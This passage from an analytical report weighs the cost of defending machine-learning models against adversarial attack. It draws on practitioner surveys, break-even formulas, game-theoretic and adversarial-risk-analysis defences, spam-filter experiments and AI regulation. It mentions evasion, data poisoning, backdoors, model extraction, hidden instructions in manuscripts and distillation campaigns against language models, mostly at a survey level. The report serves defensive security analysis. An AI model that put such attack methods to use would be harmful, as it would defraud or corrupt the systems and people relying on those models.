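| Too vague to classify | 9 |

Five people, or 3.6% of the sample, described an attack on machine learning, and some of those cases are doubtful. Two of the three evasion reports concerned image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third was about job seekers who spammed a system to improve their search strategy, which is closer to gaming the system than attacking it. Of the two poisoning reports, one was vague, and the other clearly described how a partner company's employees, who felt threatened by automation, had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

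With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%, and the sample wasn't random. The survey asked whether people had ever experienced a circumvention, so the 3.6% isn't a yearly rate. The survey also predates most attacks on language models. The hidden instructions in manuscripts and the millions of queries that Anthropic attributed to its rivals both came to light later, so attempts are probably more common now.

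### What outsiders can reach

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, measured the opportunity for attack instead. They asked 271 practitioners which parts of their systems a third party could reach, and compared the answers with the access each attack requires.

| Attack | What the attacker must reach | Share of respondents |
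|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | Live inputs and the model itself | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Live inputs | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | Live inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Backdoor | Training data and live inputs | 4.7% |

A quarter of the respondents allowed outsiders no access. About 16% limited them to fewer than 100 queries, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000 queries, the range that attacks in most of the black-box evasion papers in the comparison need.

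Academic papers on poisoning also tend to overstate the attacker's access. Most of those in the comparison assume that the attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the training data, while 72% of respondents gave outsiders no access to theirs. Respondents were still more exposed than that figure suggests, because at least 42% of those who kept their training data closed took some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it beforehand. Nearly half of all respondents also fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained.

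These figures cover only outsiders, so they would exclude the employees who sabotaged the labels. They also can't show how many people with access have any reason to attack.

### What counts as an attack

Apruzzese and colleagues argue in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2023) that research should consider the resources an attack requires. The phishing pages with cropped and blurred images came from their work. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues reached a similar view in "Security and Machine Learning in the Real World" (2020), after they were given full access to the software of deployed systems with millions of users. They judged unsophisticated attacks more likely than attacks that use small, calculated changes, and just as hard to stop. Many of the weaknesses were in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so making each model more accurate would not have fixed them.

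The number of attacks therefore depends largely on how an attack is defined. Someone who counts only attacks that use gradients will find almost none outside laboratories, while counting every deliberate deception of a model brings in much ordinary fraud, and perhaps the heated thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport. The broader definition is more useful for a company's budget, because a false loan application costs the lender the same however the applicant designed it. But it doesn't justify buying a robust model, since adversarial training offers little protection against a forged payslip.

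Many attacks also go unrecorded. Victims may not notice them. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect attacks on machine learning, and in the 2022 survey only 29% of respondents claimed any knowledge of the subject. One respondent described a model that got worse because one family of malware was over-represented in its training data. This looked like poisoning until the team traced it to a badly configured filter. Another team might mistake a real attack for a configuration error. Companies that do recognise an attack may prefer not to disclose it.

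Public collections have the opposite problem, because they include cases in which nobody meant any harm. MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit organisation MITRE. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) examined eight supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS. It classified three as academic experiments and three as cases in which someone found a weakness and reported it to the owner. In one of the remaining two, fraudsters in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past a tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million through false invoices. In the other, Google accused Microsoft in 2011 of copying its search results, which Microsoft denied.

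Neither case involved a small perturbation. However, Raff and colleagues excluded attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the one on Tay, so their list can't show how common simple attacks are.

### Do most companies need robust models?

Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies don't. They begin with costs. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of predictions that are attacks. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. The average cost per prediction is then

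ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A)cₙ + p × cₐ

robust model: (1 − p)(1 − A + z)cₙ + p(1 − A + z)cₐ

If an error caused by an attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, the standard and robust models are equally good when z = p × A, where z is the accuracy lost by using the robust model, p is the share of predictions under attack, and A is the standard model's accuracy. With 95% accuracy and one prediction in 100 under attack, a robust model is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which means staying above 94.05%. Defended image models typically lose 8 points or more.

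The formulas favour the robust model in two ways. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, although Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most a third of the time. They also assume that attacks do not raise the robust model's error rate, but the leading defended model for CIFAR-10 misclassifies 6% of unaltered images and 25% of attacked ones. Correcting either assumption would strengthen Raff and colleagues' case.

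Equal costs, on the other hand, favour the ordinary model, and Raff and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic. An honest borrower who gets a loan by mistake may repay some of it, while a fraudster may move the money abroad the same day. If an attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even point becomes

z = r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p)

For a model with 95% accuracy, this gives the largest loss of accuracy, in percentage points, at which a robust model still pays:

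| Share of predictions under attack | Same cost | 10 times the cost | 100 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |

A loss of 8 points would be far too much in most of these cases but acceptable in three of them. The argument therefore depends on attacks being rare and not much more damaging than ordinary mistakes.

A robust model also costs more to train. If it costs an extra D per prediction and all errors cost the same, it is worth buying only if each error costs more than D / (pA − z). Suppose a company spends an extra $100,000 on training and makes a million predictions, so D is 10 cents. If p is 1% and the accuracy loss z is half a percentage point, which is unusually small, each error would have to cost more than $22. If z is larger than pA, the robust model isn't worth buying however much an error costs. Raff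 and colleagues say that robust training can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation, which looks too high for the standard method. Bartoldson and colleagues put the figure for that method at nine times.

They claim that attacks are rare, but acknowledge that this is their own judgement. They rate black-box poisoning as "unrealistic", with a probability of about zero. The 250-document study, released in the same month as the conference that published their paper, makes that rating harder to defend for models trained on web data. They also doubt that anyone would steal a model, arguing that building one is easier and a copy always lags behind the original. The distillation campaigns suggest that some companies do consider copying a model worthwhile.

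They are more convincing when they argue that attackers usually have easier options. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could probably alter the written diagnosis instead. Malware authors can hide their code with standard packing tools, without calculating anything. Making a model robust does little to stop an attacker who has a simpler way in.

They also argue that measures outside the model are often cheaper. A company can sign each training record together with its label, require a credit card to submit queries, or retrain every quarter so that an attack designed on the old model works less well. Evtimov and colleagues add that even attackers who knew every component of a system seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so a system that stops responding after several suspicious inputs is much harder to attack. These measures have gaps too, since a thief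 can, for example, register with a stolen card.

The claim in the paper's title doesn't apply to many organizations. Raff and colleagues say robustness should be a serious concern for governments and their suppliers, banks, and companies whose models other businesses build on. The lender and the public weather agency in this report's examples are both in these groups. The paper's advice to other organizations seems sound as a starting point, provided they check the two numbers on which it depends.

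### A break-even calculation

Those formulas suit a model that faces many small attacks, such as a spam filter. For a company worried about one large attack, the yearly chance of an attempt is more useful. Suppose a robust model makes 10,000 more ordinary errors a year than the current one, at $20 each, but cuts an attack's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1. A successful attack costs $2 million.

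yearly cost of the robust model = 10,000 × $20 = $200,000

saving per attempt = (0.5 − 0.1) × $2,000,000 = $800,000

The robust model is worth buying only if the chance of an attempt in a given year is above 25% ($200,000 / $800,000). At 5%, the company would spend $200,000 to avoid an expected loss of $40,000.

The result depends heavily on how well the defence works. If an attacker who knows the defence still succeeds with a probability of 0.4, the saving per attempt falls to $200,000, and the robust model breaks even only if an attempt is certain every year. Published defences have often failed by more than this.

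The company should also compare the robust model with other measures rather than with doing nothing. Suppose a manual check of large transactions costs $50,000 a year and cuts the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2. It saves $600,000 per attempt, so it is worth its cost if the yearly chance of an attempt is above 8.3%. With the check in place, a robust model that again cuts the chance of success to a fifth, from 0.2 to 0.04, saves $320,000 per attempt and is worth its cost only if the yearly chance is above 62.5%. This supports the advice of Raff and colleagues more strongly than a low attack rate does, because it still applies to a company that expects an attack in most years.

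### When other people bear the loss

Now suppose the model issues public storm warnings. An attack that hides a storm costs the agency $2 million in repairs and inquiries, but it costs the public $500 million in damage and deaths that a warning would have prevented. If the public's losses are counted and the other numbers stay the same, protection saves about $200 million per attempt, and the break-even chance of an attempt falls from 25% to 0.1% a year, or one attempt in a thousand years.

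An agency that counts only its own losses would still get 25%. If the real chance were 5%, it would refuse to spend $200,000 on protection worth $10 million a year to the public. A credit bureau whose model many banks use would likewise bear only part of the loss if someone corrupted it. This is a reason for governments to set minimum standards or pay for the protection themselves.

However, the robust model isn't always the better choice when the stakes are larger, because its ordinary errors become more expensive too. Suppose it is slightly less accurate and misses one more real storm every 20 years. At $500 million a storm, that costs the public $25 million a year, and the break-even chance rises to 12.5%. The agency would do better to keep the main model and look for protection that doesn't reduce accuracy, such as comparing every forecast with one from a physics-based model.

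### Worst cases and games

All these calculations need the probability of an attempted attack, and a company that has never noticed an attack has no record to estimate it from. Worst-case analysis, including adversarial training, avoids the problem by assuming that the most damaging attack will happen. This assumption helps show how much harm is possible, but it is a poor guide to spending because it treats the yearly chance of an attack as 100%. In the example, it would justify spending up to $800,000 a year to protect a company that nobody has any reason to attack.

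Game theory gives the attacker aims and costs. Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes how the 2004 model by Dalvi and colleagues does this for a spam filter:

1. The defender trains the best filter for unaltered messages.
2. The spammer, who knows the filter completely, finds the cheapest change that gets each message through.
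3. The defender, who knows the spammer's costs completely, works out which original messages could have led to the one received, and adjusts the filter accordingly.

The spammer could then respond to the new filter, and so on, but Dalvi and colleagues stop after these three steps.

The weak point is the assumption that each side knows the other's payoffs, which game theorists call common knowledge. A bank doesn't know what a fraudster pays for a stolen identity, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess can make the solution fail. In the earlier gaming example, the lender raised its cut-off to 630 because a loan was worth 100 to an applicant and each extra point cost 2. If a point really costs 1, applicants who start at 530 can reach 630 without spending more than the loan is worth to them, and the higher cut-off no longer keeps them out. Some researchers have used Bayesian games, in which players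 are unsure of each other's payoffs, but Gallego Alcalá found only one such attempt in this field, for regression.

### Simulating an uncertain attacker

Adversarial risk analysis is a Bayesian method that doesn't assume the defender knows the attacker's payoffs. The defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker wants and believes, works out what each possible attacker would do, and prepares for the possible attacks according to how likely each one is. David Ríos Insua, who helped develop the method, was one of Gallego Alcalá's supervisors.

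Let x be a record as it was before any attack and x′ the record that the defender receives. An ordinary classifier treats x′ as if it were x. An adversary-aware classifier allows for the possibility that someone changed it. For a bank checking payments, the rule is to choose the decision d with the highest value of

u(d, fraud) × P(fraud) × Σ P(x′ | x, fraud) × P(x | fraud) + u(d, honest) × P(honest) × P(x′ | honest)

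Here u is the value of decision d to the bank in each case, and the sum runs over every original record x that a fraudster could have turned into x′. The second half has no sum because honest customers don't alter their records.

Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent, and the bank reviews every payment over $1,000 to a new payee. A $990 payment to a new payee arrives. About 2% of honest payments look like this, and so do 5% of frauds without being altered. Another 60% of frauds start out slightly above $1,000, and the fraudster could lower the amount to avoid review. Missing a fraud costs the bank 20 times as much as a needless review, so a review is worthwhile if the chance of fraud exceeds 1 in 21, or 4.8%.

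| Assumed share of those fraudsters who lower the amount | Chance that the $990 payment is fraud | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary classifier) | 2.5% | Accept |
| Half | 15% | Review |
| All (the attacker's response is certain) | 25% | Review |

To estimate that share, the bank simulates the fraudster. In Gallego Alcalá's version, the fraudster picks whichever change seems least likely to get the payment flagged. The bank knows how likely its model is to flag each version of the payment, but not how likely the fraudster thinks it is. It therefore draws the fraudster's belief from a probability distribution centred on the model's figure, finds the change the fraudster would choose given that belief, and repeats this many times. If 500 of 1,000 simulated fraudsters lower the amount to $990, the estimate is one half.

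The general method allows the fraudster's aims to be uncertain, but this version fixes them and varies only the fraudster's beliefs. Getting caught has a value of 0, getting through has a value of 1, and changing a record doesn't reduce either value. The rule also takes the overall share of frauds from past data, which works for spam or card payments but not for an attack that has never happened.

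### Four spam filters under attack

Gallego Alcalá tested ordinary classifiers on a public dataset of 4,601 emails, 39.4% of them spam. The dataset recorded which of 54 words each email contained. In the tests, an attacker could change the words in spam messages.

| Classifier | Accuracy on clean data | Accuracy on attacked data |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Logistic regression | 92.8% | 68.1% |
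| Neural network | 90.5% | 76.4% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 66.3% |

The attack reversed the ranking of the filters, moving the random forest from first on clean data to last and naive Bayes from last to first. A filter that let every message through would be right 60.6% of the time, only about six percentage points less than the random forest under attack.

Applying the full decision rule to every message would take too long, because 54 words, each present or absent, allow 2⁵⁴ possible original messages. Gallego Alcalá's scalable method instead builds the defence into training, using equal amounts of clean and attacked data. It also averages the predictions of several versions of the model, to reflect the attacker's uncertainty about which one the defender uses. Two filters protected this way, a logistic regression and a neural network, scored 94.6% and 96.0% on attacked messages, compared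 with 93.1% and 93.7% for their unprotected versions on clean messages.

It is odd for a filter to do better under attack than an ordinary filter does without one. Gallego Alcalá suggests that training against an adversary also prevents overfitting. It may also be that the test used the kind of attack the filters had trained on, and altered spam may be easy to recognise once a model has learned the alterations. In this experiment the method also left out uncertainty about which attack the spammer would choose. The results therefore support training on attacked examples and averaging several models, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone can estimate an attacker's intentions.

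The same approach held up better than ordinary adversarial training on images of handwritten digits as attacks grew stronger. Gallego Alcalá tested it on these images with the FGSM and PGD attacks, but not with an adaptive attack.

### When the probabilities are guesses

The probabilities used in adversarial risk analysis may be guesses. Gallego Alcalá acknowledges that the spread of the fraudster's beliefs "has to be tuned" according to how much the defender knows about the attacker. A simulation with 100,000 draws looks precise even if its assumptions are wrong, because more draws only reduce the error in the calculation.

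Sometimes a rough estimate is enough. In the payment example, reviewing the $990 payment is the right decision whenever more than about 8% of the fraudsters who could lower the amount do so. The right decision is therefore the same whether the true figure is 30% or 90%.

The company deciding on a robust model is in a harder position. Suppose one person is able to attack it, and an attempt costs that person $1.5 million, including the risk of punishment. With a 0.5 chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile only if success would bring in more than $3 million. The company doesn't know the possible gain, so it assumes that any amount up to some maximum is equally likely:

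| Assumed maximum gain | Chance of an attempt | Expected yearly loss without protection |
|---|---|---|
| $3.2 million | 6% | $62,500 |
| $4 million | 25% | $250,000 |
| $6 million | 50% | $1,000,000 × 0.5 = $500,000 |

The simulation accounts for deterrence, which the simple break-even calculation left out. If the robust model cuts the chance of success to 0.1 and the attacker knows this, an attempt is worthwhile only for a gain above $15 million, so nobody tries. The model therefore prevents the whole expected loss, and it pays for itself when the chance of an attempt is above 20%, instead of 25%. But raising the attacker's assumed maximum gain from $3.2 million to $4 million changes the answer from "don't buy" to "buy", and the company has no good way to choose between the two figures.

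A company can measure some of these numbers. Raff and colleagues recommend thoroughly checking a random sample of predictions. If a company checks 3,000 and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that fewer than one prediction in 1,000 is an attack, as long as its checkers would recognise one. In the earlier table, the acceptable loss of accuracy is then at most 0.9 points if an attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error. A company can also hire people to attack its system to estimate roughly how likely an attack is to succeed, but this doesn't show how often anyone will try. Neither method helps much with a rare attack on a storm warning.

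For such cases, giving a range is more honest than giving a single probability. If a measure is worth its cost across the whole range, the organisation can buy it without agreeing on the exact probability. The manual check meets this test if the whole range is above 8.3%. If a measure is worth its cost only in the upper half of the range, somebody has to decide how much risk to accept, and analysts shouldn't hide that decision in a simulation.

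### Legal duties

Some organisations must protect their models even if protection costs them more than they expect to lose from an attack. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, and these measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. A provider therefore has to assess how likely and how harmful an attack would be, but can't skip protection simply because its customers would bear the loss.

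The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that score people's creditworthiness, decide who qualifies for public benefits, or serve as safety components in the electricity supply. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud, although determined fraudsters try to evade them every day.

The EU has postponed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A lender that trains a new scoring model now will probably still be using it when the duties begin.

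The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires EU banks to manage the risks to their computer systems, test those systems, oversee their technology suppliers and report major incidents to regulators. The reports should produce better records of some attacks, but a bank may not have to report a false loan application that never compromised its network.

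The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before use, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. They must stop using any system that doesn't meet these requirements unless a senior official grants a waiver. The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary but more specific about attacks. Under the code, developers and operators should include data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference in their threat models, which they should review regularly.
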